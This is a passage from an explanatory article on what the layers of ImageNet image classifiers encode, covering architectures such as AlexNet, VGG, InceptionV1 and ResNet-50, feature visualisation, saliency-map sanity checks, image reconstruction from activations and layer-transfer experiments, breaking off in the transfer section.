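# What the layers of ImageNet classifiers encode: feature visualisation, probing and representation similarity

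## ImageNet classifiers and their layers

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as "Siberian husky" or "screwdriver". It passes the pixels through anywhere from eight to more than a hundred layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layers before it. Training specifies only the correct answer for each image. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the error depends on every weight in the network, and the weights are adjusted to reduce it. Because nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute, researchers have to find out by experiment what they encode. Since 2009, they have tried to do this by making pictures of what parts of a layer respond to, training classifiers on a layer's output, and scoring how similar two layers are.

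### The classification task

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The classifiers train on a subset that the organisers of an annual competition chose as a common benchmark. From 2012 on, this subset had 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The images came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended object. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

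None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains another, and 120 of them are dog breeds, because the organisers replaced 90 classes with breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions. Training therefore rewards a network for telling dogs apart in about an eighth of the classes, so some part of the network probably specialises in fur, ears or snouts. Each image has only one label, even if it shows several things.

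Researchers usually report the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. The top-1 error considers only the highest-scoring class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human, and that the organisers then retired the classification track.

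### Convolution, channels and receptive fields

A colour photograph enters the network as three channels, that is, three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, typically 224 by 224. A convolutional layer turns this stack of channels into another stack. It holds a set of filters, small blocks of learned weights that span a few positions in height and width and run through the input channels in depth. At each position the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. For filter $c$ at position $(i,j)$ the output is

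$$a_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{m}\sum_{u,v} w_c(u,v,m)\,x_m(si+u,\;sj+v)\Big)$$

where $x_m$ is input channel $m$, $w_c$ holds the filter's weights, $b_c$ is the constant and $s$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. One filter slid across the whole image produces one new channel, which works as a map of where the filter's pattern occurs.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) gives the layer sizes of AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights and a stride of 4, and it outputs a 55 × 55 grid with 96 channels, or 290,400 numbers. Max-pooling layers between some of the convolutional layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a channel.

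A number in AlexNet's first layer depends on an 11-by-11 patch of the photograph. Further up, each filter covers several positions of the layer below, and each of those already depends on a patch of its own, so the region widens. This region is the receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels as

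$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

with $k_l$ the filter width and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$. Each layer adds $k_l-1$ positions, and a position is worth as many pixels as the earlier strides multiply to. Three stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels.

The formula gives 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels for AlexNet's five convolutional layers. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists smaller values from the second layer on (47 to 151). Those values fit 2 × 2 pooling, but AlexNet uses overlapping 3 × 3 pooling.

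The formula gives the maximum size of the receptive field. In deep networks the field can be larger than the image, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, and the excess covers the padding around the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Pixels near the centre have more influence because they reach the output by more paths than pixels at the edge.

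### AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50

Four networks recur in studies of ImageNet layers. AlexNet is the shallowest, with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected ones, usually called fc6 to fc8. A fully connected layer has no grid of positions, because each of its outputs depends on everything in the layer before. The last, fc8, produces 1,000 scores, one per class. AlexNet was too big for one graphics card of the time, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split its channels across two. As a result, the filters of conv2, conv4 and conv5 take input only from the channels on their own card.

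Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), tested the effect of depth in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* by building otherwise similar networks of 11 to 19 layers. Later work mostly uses the versions with 16 and 19 layers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In both, every filter is 3 × 3. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 area as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, but with $C$ channels throughout they need $27C^2$ weights instead of $49C^2$, and they set negative values to zero three times instead of once. Pooling divides the convolutional layers into five groups, so conv4_2 is the second layer of the fourth group. In VGG-16, the receptive field grows from 3 pixels across at conv1_1 to 40 at conv3_3 and 196 at conv5_3.

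*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which won in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet and replaced the single sequence of layers with modules containing parallel branches. The network has a few ordinary layers followed by nine of these modules, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs four branches on the same input and joins their channels into one stack. Three branches end in 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, and the fourth is built around max-pooling. In mixed3a the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in all. Channels in the same layer can therefore have different receptive fields, as *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out for all networks with parallel paths. By the formula above, the receptive fields of mixed3a's 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters are 27, 43 and 59 pixels wide in the photograph.

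When training InceptionV1, Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers to the outputs of mixed4a and mixed4d. They added these classifiers' errors to the total with a weight of 0.3, and removed the classifiers after training. This trained the middle layers directly to carry information about the class, which may partly explain why such information is later found there.

ResNet-50 belongs to a family that began with a puzzle about depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained a plain network of 34 layers and found that it did worse than one of 18, even on the training images, although the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and pass the result along unchanged. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of layers computes a correction $\mathcal{F}(x)$ to its input, and the network adds the input back:

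$$y=\mathcal{F}(x)+x$$

Adding skip connections reduced the top-1 error of the 34-layer network from 28.54% to 25.03%, but barely changed that of the 18-layer network, which went from 27.94% to 27.88%. The deeper network therefore became the more accurate of the two.

ResNet-50 has a single convolutional layer, conv1, followed by stages conv2_x to conv5_x, which contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks of three convolutional layers each. The final classifier brings the count to 50. Each block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so neighbouring blocks can be expected to have similar outputs. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, He and colleagues measured how strongly the layers inside the blocks responded and found that each layer tended to modify the signal less in networks with more layers.

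The table compares the four classifiers. The validation errors are for single networks. AlexNet's comes from Simonyan and Zisserman, and the other three come from a comparison by He and colleagues that averaged over ten crops of each image. The receptive fields come from Araujo and colleagues, except InceptionV1's, which follows from their formula applied along the widest path.

| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Convolutional layers or stages | Final receptive field (pixels) | Top-5 error |
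|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | conv1–conv5 | 195 | 18.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | conv1_1–conv5_3 | 212 | 9.33% |
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | 22 | early layers, then mixed3a–mixed5b | 715 | 9.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | conv1, then conv2_x–conv5_x | 483 | 6.71% |

### Units, directions and the representation matrix

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one output of a fully connected layer. An activation is the number a unit outputs for a given image, either at one position or averaged over positions. Many papers call a unit a "neuron", but some use the word differently. Krizhevsky and colleagues count each position of each channel as a separate neuron, so AlexNet's conv1 has 96 units but 290,400 neurons by their count.

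The layer mixed4c, in the middle of InceptionV1, outputs a grid of 14 × 14 positions with 512 channels. At each position, the 512 activations form a vector $a$ in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the activation along it is the weighted sum $v\cdot a$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions matter because the next layer's filters take weighted sums over many channels, so the network could represent a property of the image along a mixture of units just as well as in a single unit. But the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to think that units are not arbitrary axes.

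A layer's representation is the matrix $X$ of its activations over a set of images, with one row per image and one column per unit. The activations of a fully connected layer already have this form, but a convolutional layer produces a height × width × channels block for each image, and the analyst has to choose how to flatten these blocks into a matrix.

Averaging each channel over its positions gives mixed4c 512 columns. This discards location, so a dog on the left and the same dog on the right produce nearly the same row. It also blurs the difference between strong local responses and weak widespread ones, since a channel with an activation of 19.6 at one position and zero at the other 195 has the same average as a channel with 0.1 everywhere.

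Giving each channel at each position its own column preserves all of this, but it produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 columns. The two dogs now give quite different rows. With 10,000 images, there are about ten times as many columns as rows, so a linear classifier has enough free weights to fit almost any labelling of those images, including a random one. Similarity measures that search for correlated directions have the same problem.

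A third option treats every position as a row. Ten thousand images then yield 1.96 million rows and 512 columns, but positions in the same image cover overlapping areas and are far from independent examples. Comparing two layers with different grid sizes also requires resizing one of the grids.

The effect of averaging over positions depends on the network and the layer. InceptionV1 averages the 7 × 7 × 1,024 output of mixed5b to 1,024 numbers before its final classifier, so averaging there loses nothing that the network uses later. ResNet-50 ends in the same way. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 7 × 7 positions, so averaging its input would remove information that the network uses. Averaging the middle layers of all four networks would also remove such information, because the next layer receives the full grid.

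### Three questions about one layer

Feature visualisation helps show which images give a particular unit a high activation, such as one of the 512 units in mixed4c. It does this by constructing such an image, usually through optimisation.

One can also ask what can be read out of the layer as a whole, such as whether its activations separate Siberian huskies from Eskimo dogs, two of the 1,000 classes. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations while the network stays frozen. Simonyan and Zisserman did something close to this when they removed VGG's last layer and trained linear classifiers for other datasets on the 4,096 activations beneath it, although they wanted a good classifier rather than to study the layer.

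One can also ask whether mixed4c arranges images in the same way as another layer, such as the last block of conv4_x in ResNet-50. That layer has 1,024 units with no predefined match to the 512 in mixed4c, but both layers can be given the same images. One can then check whether an image of a husky that lies closer to an Eskimo dog than to a screwdriver in one layer also does so in the other. Similarity measures summarise many such comparisons in one number.

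Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Let $X$ be the matrix of averaged activations. Multiplying it by a rotation $Q$, a square matrix with $QQ^{\top}=I$, preserves every distance between images, because $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top}=XX^{\top}$. Any linear probe with weights $w$ also has a counterpart with weights $Q^{\top}w$, since $XQQ^{\top}w=Xw$. But each column of $XQ$ is a blend of the 512 original columns, and the images that activate it most will generally be different. A real layer could not look exactly like $XQ$, which would contain negative activations, but the example shows that identical probe results and a perfect similarity score can leave open what the individual units respond to.

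A probe can also read information that has little effect on how a layer arranges images. If a single direction in mixed4c separates the two breeds, shrinking the activations along it to a hundredth of their size makes the distances between images almost independent of breed. A probe can still separate the breeds by using a weight a hundred times larger, provided its training does not penalise large weights. Deleting the direction altogether makes the probe fail, but a similarity score would show almost no difference between the shrunken and deleted versions.

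Pictures of single units also give an incomplete account of a layer. A unit whose strongest activations all come from images of huskies may still respond moderately to snow or wolves. The layer might separate dog breeds well without any husky unit, through slight preferences across hundreds of units that only become apparent in a weighted sum. A probe may find such a sum, but this doesn't show that the next layer, mixed4d, computes anything like it.

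## The first pictures of intermediate layers, 2009 to 2014

The filters of a network's first layer are easy to view because their weights correspond to pixels. Each conv1 filter in AlexNet is an 11 × 11 × 3 block of numbers that can be printed as a tiny colour image. This image also shows what the unit responds to most. Before negative values are set to zero, the unit computes $w\cdot x+b$ from an image patch $x$, and among patches with the same overall contrast, a multiple of $w$ makes this sum largest. In conv2, the weights apply to the channels of conv1 instead of to colours, so a printed conv2 filter means little to a viewer. Blending the conv1 filters in proportion to conv2's weights would ignore the pooling and the removal of negative values between the two layers.

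Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the best input instead. They kept the trained weights $\theta$ fixed and looked for the image that maximises the activation $h_{ij}$ of unit $i$ in layer $j$:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta,x)$$

The constraint on the length $\lVert x\rVert$ stops the search from raising the activation by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random pixels. Backpropagation gives the gradient, which is how much the activation would change with each pixel. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, rescales the image to length $\rho$ and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues called this activation maximisation.

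Erhan and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers, not ImageNet classifiers. The networks learned without labels from 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. For a given unit, the search led to roughly the same pattern from most of nine random starts, and patterns in the third layer included corners and shapes resembling digits. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer led to a single pattern, and Erhan and colleagues doubted that it would give simple answers for larger images. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 125 times as many pixels as a 20 × 20 patch.

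A simpler option is to collect the real images that most activate a unit. Erhan and colleagues objected that this leaves open how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters.

### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from real images and tried to solve the last of these problems. They trained a close relative of AlexNet on ImageNet and found the nine strongest activations of each unit they examined across the validation images. They then traced each activation back to the pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's own operations in reverse and needs no training. The procedure is as follows:

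1. Run the photograph through the classifier. At every max-pooling layer, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. In the layer of interest, keep the chosen activation and set all others to zero.
3. Unpool, by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded and filling the other positions with zeros.
4. Rectify, by replacing negative values with zero, since the classifier's activations are never negative either.
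5. Filter with the transposed weights. In practice this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally, so that a value spreads back over the positions and channels that fed into it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out the unpooling where there is no pooling layer, until the signal reaches the pixels.

If $R_{n+1}$ is the signal arriving from above, $U_{s}$ the unpooling with switches $s$ and $W_n$ the layer's filters written as a matrix, one round computes

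$$R_n=W_n^{\top}\max\big(0,\;U_{s}(R_{n+1})\big)$$

Max-pooling discards the exact position of each maximum, and the switches restore those positions from the photograph in use. The switches therefore differ between photographs, although the weights stay the same. Each picture looks like a fragment of its photograph, so a unit has a different picture for each of its nine images.

### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in layers 1 to 5

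The filters of layer 1 were mostly edges at various angles and patches of colour. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and to text. Many units in layer 4 were more specific to particular classes, and their pictures showed dog faces or birds' legs. In layer 5 the pictures showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. For one layer-5 unit, the deconvnet pictures highlighted the grass behind the objects in the nine image patches, which seemed to have little else in common.

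Zeiler and Fergus also tested how layers respond when they shifted, enlarged or rotated a photograph. Across five photographs, small changes had a large effect on the activations of layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7, the last layer before the class scores. The output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the photographs, but generally not when they rotated them.

In another test, they covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and scored how often the resulting changes in activation differed in sign from one dog to another, so lower scores mean more consistent changes. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the image. Covering an eye changed the layer in a fairly consistent way, although the training data had no labels for eyes. In layer 7 the scores were almost the same,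 at 0.068 to 0.069 for the parts of the face and 0.073 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus thought this might be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The test used only five dogs, so these results are suggestive at best.

Zeiler and Fergus followed units during training by visualising each unit's strongest activation at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Some sudden jumps in the pictures occurred because a different photograph began to produce the strongest activation, so not every jump means that the unit changed abruptly.

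### Changing AlexNet's first layer

The pictures also showed two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. To correct the faults, they reduced the stride to 2 and the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7.

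Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 validation error of 18.1% and a top-1 error of 40.5%. The new network reduced these to 16.5% and 38.4%. A combination of six of their networks reached a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets trained on the same data. The new network also dropped AlexNet's division of channels between two graphics cards, so the changes to the first layer may not account for the whole gain.

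### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the classifier used the object itself or its surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top prediction.

They recorded the most active layer-5 unit in the same way. Its activation fell when the square covered the region shown in its deconvnet picture, and they concluded that the pictures were genuine. The test supports the location shown in the picture, but it is weaker evidence that the picture's details matter to the unit, because a method that copied every edge in the right region would also pass.

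The test also showed that the most active unit can respond to something other than what the classifier mainly relies on, so a picture of that unit can be misleading about the reason for a decision. In a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 unit responded to text on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct class, "car wheel", depended mostly on the wheel. In another photograph, the most active unit responded to people's faces, but the classifier was sensitive to the Afghan hound beside them.

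### Features from each layer on other datasets

Zeiler and Fergus then tested how well each layer's features transfer to other datasets. They cut the ImageNet-trained network off after a given layer and trained what amounts to a linear probe on that layer's activations. The table gives the accuracy on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two collections of photographs with about 100 and 256 object categories.

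| Layers kept | Caltech-101 (30 training images per class) | Caltech-256 (60 per class) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 1–2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 1–3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 1–4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 1–5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 1–7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy stopped improving at layer 5 on Caltech-101, but the fully connected layers added another six points on Caltech-256. The same architecture trained from scratch on the Caltech images reached 46.5% on Caltech-101 and 38.8% on Caltech-256, so most of the useful features were learned from ImageNet. Some photographs appeared in both ImageNet and the Caltech sets, so Zeiler and Fergus removed them from the ImageNet data and retrained the network before testing.

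### Class images and gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, returned to activation maximisation and applied it to an ImageNet classifier. Their network resembled AlexNet but had fewer channels in some layers. They searched for an image $I$ with a high score $S_c$ for class $c$:

$$\arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises extreme pixel values and replaces the fixed length in the 2009 method. They maximised the raw score instead of the probability, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall. The pictures were recognisable but mixed several aspects of the class in one frame, such as different views of an animal. Later researchers made such images much clearer with stronger constraints.

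The second technique in the paper starts from a given photograph $I_0$. Near $I_0$ the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The larger a pixel's weight, the more a small change to that pixel would alter the score. Simonyan and colleagues drew the largest absolute weight over the three colours at each pixel and called the result a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. They used the maps as the starting point for outlining objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and had an error of 46.4%, although their network was trained without object locations. The winner, which had trained on locations, had an error of 29.9%.

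Simonyan and colleagues also showed that a deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as this gradient. Backpropagation, too, filters with transposed weights and sends the signal through max-pooling to the position of the maximum. The two differ only at the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. If $y$ is the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and $R$ is the signal on the way down, then the signal passed on is

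$$\text{gradient: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0]\qquad\qquad \text{deconvnet: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they had tried the first rule and found the pictures much less clear. The choice that separates a deconvnet from a plain gradient thus had a lot to do with how the pictures looked.

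### Random directions

All of this work on hidden layers assumed that single units are the right things to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned that. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of a layer for image $x$. Instead of the images that activate a single unit most, they looked for those with the highest activation along a random direction $v$:

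$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{I}}\;\phi(x)\cdot v$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images that the network did not train on. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme, just as the top images for a unit did, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, where $\mathcal{I}$ was the ImageNet validation images.

If that is right, a researcher who finds a "dog face" unit has learned little about the unit, because a random mixture of units would have produced an equally convincing theme. The layer could just as well store its information along other axes, so it would make more sense to study the space of activations as a whole, as Szegedy and colleagues recommended. The shared theme may arise because a late layer already places similar photographs close together, so the photographs that score highest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours.

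The evidence was thin, though, because Szegedy and colleagues showed a few rows of images, judged them by eye, and did not count how many units or random directions had a clear theme. *Network Dissection* (2017) automated such a count for an AlexNet trained on scenes and found that randomly rotating conv5 removed 80% of the distinct concepts that single units matched. The ReLU also acts on each unit separately, which makes the units what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a "privileged basis", a set of axes that training may encourage features to line up with.

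### How much of a picture comes from the unit

A separate doubt concerns the deconvnet pictures themselves and also applies to guided backpropagation. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced this method for networks without max-pooling, which have no switches to record. Guided backpropagation applies both ReLU rules, passing $R$ on only where $y>0$ and $R>0$, and produces even sharper pictures than the deconvnet.

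Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the most direct test in 2016, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They kept the switches and ReLU records from one photograph and changed only the unit at the start of the backward pass. They compared AlexNet's most active unit with another unit and with a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures hardly changed, especially for deep layers, so most of what a viewer sees comes from the photograph, through the switches and ReLU records. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out that activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates those records as the image changes.

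Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why this happens. They considered a network with one convolutional layer of random filters $w$, followed by random weights $V$ to a class score. For an image patch $p$, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to $p$ and have a positive $V$. A filter responds only if $w\cdot p>0$, that is, if it points to the same side as the patch. The other components of these filters are random and cancel out, which leaves the direction of the patch. If all the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter is

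$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V,0)\;w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot p>0]\big]=\frac{c^{2}}{2\pi}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

Together, the patches approximately reconstruct the original photograph, even though the network is untrained. With the plain gradient, $V$ can be positive or negative, so the average is zero and only noise remains. A deconvnet also produces noise if the network has no max-pooling. With max-pooling, the switches mostly point to positions where the filter responded, so the deconvnet behaves like guided backpropagation.

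The small size of the filters also matters, because it takes fewer random filters to reproduce a small patch than a large one. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional layer with 64 filters recovered a photograph of a cat better than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units did, even though the fully connected layer was given a smaller version of the photograph.

In a trained VGG-16, the recovery is only partial because the learned filters block some patches, such as plain background. The pictures therefore contain some information about the network, but almost none about the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues found that the pictures for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with deconvnets and guided backpropagation than with the gradient. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", the gradient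 map changed a lot, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general test. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random values, one block at a time from the top down. The gradient map changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture throughout. Its pictures closely resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that deconvnets, guided backpropagation and most related methods are unaffected by the weights of later layers.

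Some researchers have defended the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. With photographs that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the proof by Nie and colleagues to a wider family of methods, but they take the result to mean that the pictures show which information from the input the network used. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that the scores used in the test can stay misleadingly high, because some structure from the image survives when the top layers become random. The first two papers concern which parts of a photograph matter for the output, and neither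 shows that the pictures can be used to distinguish one hidden unit from another.

Zeiler and Fergus's descriptions of their layers are affected to different degrees. They chose the nine photographs for each unit by its activation alone, without using the deconvnet, so a "dog face" unit did respond most strongly to photographs with dog faces. The grass unit is more doubtful, because its photographs had no obvious theme and the evidence for grass came from the deconvnet pictures. Covering the grass in those nine photographs and measuring the unit again would have been a better test. The nine photographs are the same kind of evidence that Szegedy and colleagues also obtained for random directions.

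## Reading information out of a layer, 2014 to 2026

AlexNet's fc7 layer has 4,096 units, too many for anyone to work out what the whole layer encodes by looking at pictures of single units. From 2014 on, researchers tried to use all of a layer's activations together to recover either the input photograph or some fact about it, such as its class or the outline of an object.

### Reconstructing the photograph

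Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for an image that gives a layer the same activations as a chosen photograph. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$ and $\Phi_0$ its activations for the photograph. Leaving out a scaling constant, the search minimises

$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2}+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j}|x_{i,j}|^{6}+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

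The first term is the mismatch between the activations, the second penalises extreme pixel values, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise. Like activation maximisation, the search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient, so anything recognisable in the result comes from the layer's activations or from the two penalties.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 validation photographs from their activations at each layer of AlexNet. They expressed the remaining mismatch between the activations of the reconstruction and the original as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. It was 10.0% at conv1, 25.7% at conv5, 18.6% at fc6 and 8.5% at fc8. The figure is low at fc8 because many images have almost the same class scores and the search easily found one, not because it recovered the photograph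 well. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

With a much weaker smoothing penalty, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. The activations alone therefore do not determine a photograph, and the image that the search produces depends partly on the penalties.

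Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion. This decoder $f$ takes the activations as input and outputs an image, and training minimises the average pixel error over ImageNet photographs. The best possible decoder has a simple form:

$$f(\Phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[x \mid \Phi(x)=\Phi_0\big]$$

The reconstruction is the average of all photographs that could have produced the given activations. Anything that varies among those photographs is blurred, so the blur shows what the activations leave undetermined. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) explains the over-smoothed pictures the same way.

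| AlexNet layers | Search by Mahendran and Vedaldi | Decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox |
|---|---|---|
| conv1–conv2 | Nearly a copy of the photograph | Very similar to the photograph |
| conv3–conv5 | Faithful but increasingly fuzzy | Similar, with less and less fine detail |
| fc6–fc7 | Similar parts, rearranged or repeated | Blurred, with the right colours and rough positions |
| fc8 | A few recognisable parts | Blurred, with the right colours and rough positions |

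The decoder's error at fc6 was about twice that at conv5. From fc6 on, the decoder recovers colours and positions that the search loses. The search only has to match activations, which a shift in colour may change very little. The decoder is trained to reduce pixel error, and wrong colours greatly increase that error, so training pushes it to use any faint trace of colour.

The decoder also learns what photographs usually look like, which can make a layer seem to contain more information than it does. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale photographs. These decoders often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour information. A better test used a photograph of a red apple that they recoloured green and blue. The decoder recovered the colour precisely from fc8, whereas a decoder relying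 only on the typical colours of objects would not produce a blue apple.

The quality of the reconstruction depended little on the five largest class scores, so most of this information was in the small scores of unlikely classes. In fc6 and fc7, replacing every non-zero activation with the same constant hardly changed the reconstructions, so most of the information about the image is in which units are active. When Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet's weights for reconstruction, they recovered photographs almost perfectly from conv5. A layer of that size can therefore hold much more detail than conv5 keeps in the classifier, and the loss comes mainly from training for classification.

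In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared two newer image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, by using decoders to reconstruct images from their features. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. Its training adds tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images, but the two encoders also trained on somewhat different data, so the added tasks may not explain the whole gap. Both encoders are transformers that learned from images paired with text, so the results do not carry over directly to ImageNet classifiers.

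Allakhverdov and colleagues also edited the features before decoding them. They computed the features of photographs before and after swapping the red and blue channels, then fitted one orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation or reflection, that maps the features of the originals to those of the swapped versions at every position. When they applied $Q$ to a photograph's features and decoded the result, the image came out with red and blue swapped. This shows that the encoder represents colour consistently across images, which a good reconstruction alone does not establish.

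### Cutting AlexNet and retraining the top

A reconstruction counts every pixel, including those that don't matter for recognising anything. Zeiler and Fergus had instead tested how useful each layer was for classifying other datasets. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, turned this into a controlled experiment within ImageNet. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an AlexNet on each half. Then they did the following for every cut $n$ from 1 to 7:

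1. Copy the first $n$ layers of the network trained on A and freeze their weights.
2. Fill the layers above with random weights and train them on B.
3. As a control, do the same with the first $n$ layers of the network trained on B itself.

If $a_B$ is the accuracy of the original B network, and $a_{AB}(n)$ and $a_{BB}(n)$ are those of the transferred network and the control, the loss from transfer splits into two parts:

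$$a_B-a_{AB}(n)=\underbrace{a_B-a_{BB}(n)}_{\text{lost co-adaptation}}+\underbrace{a_{BB}(n)-a_{AB}(n)}_{\text{specialisation}}$$

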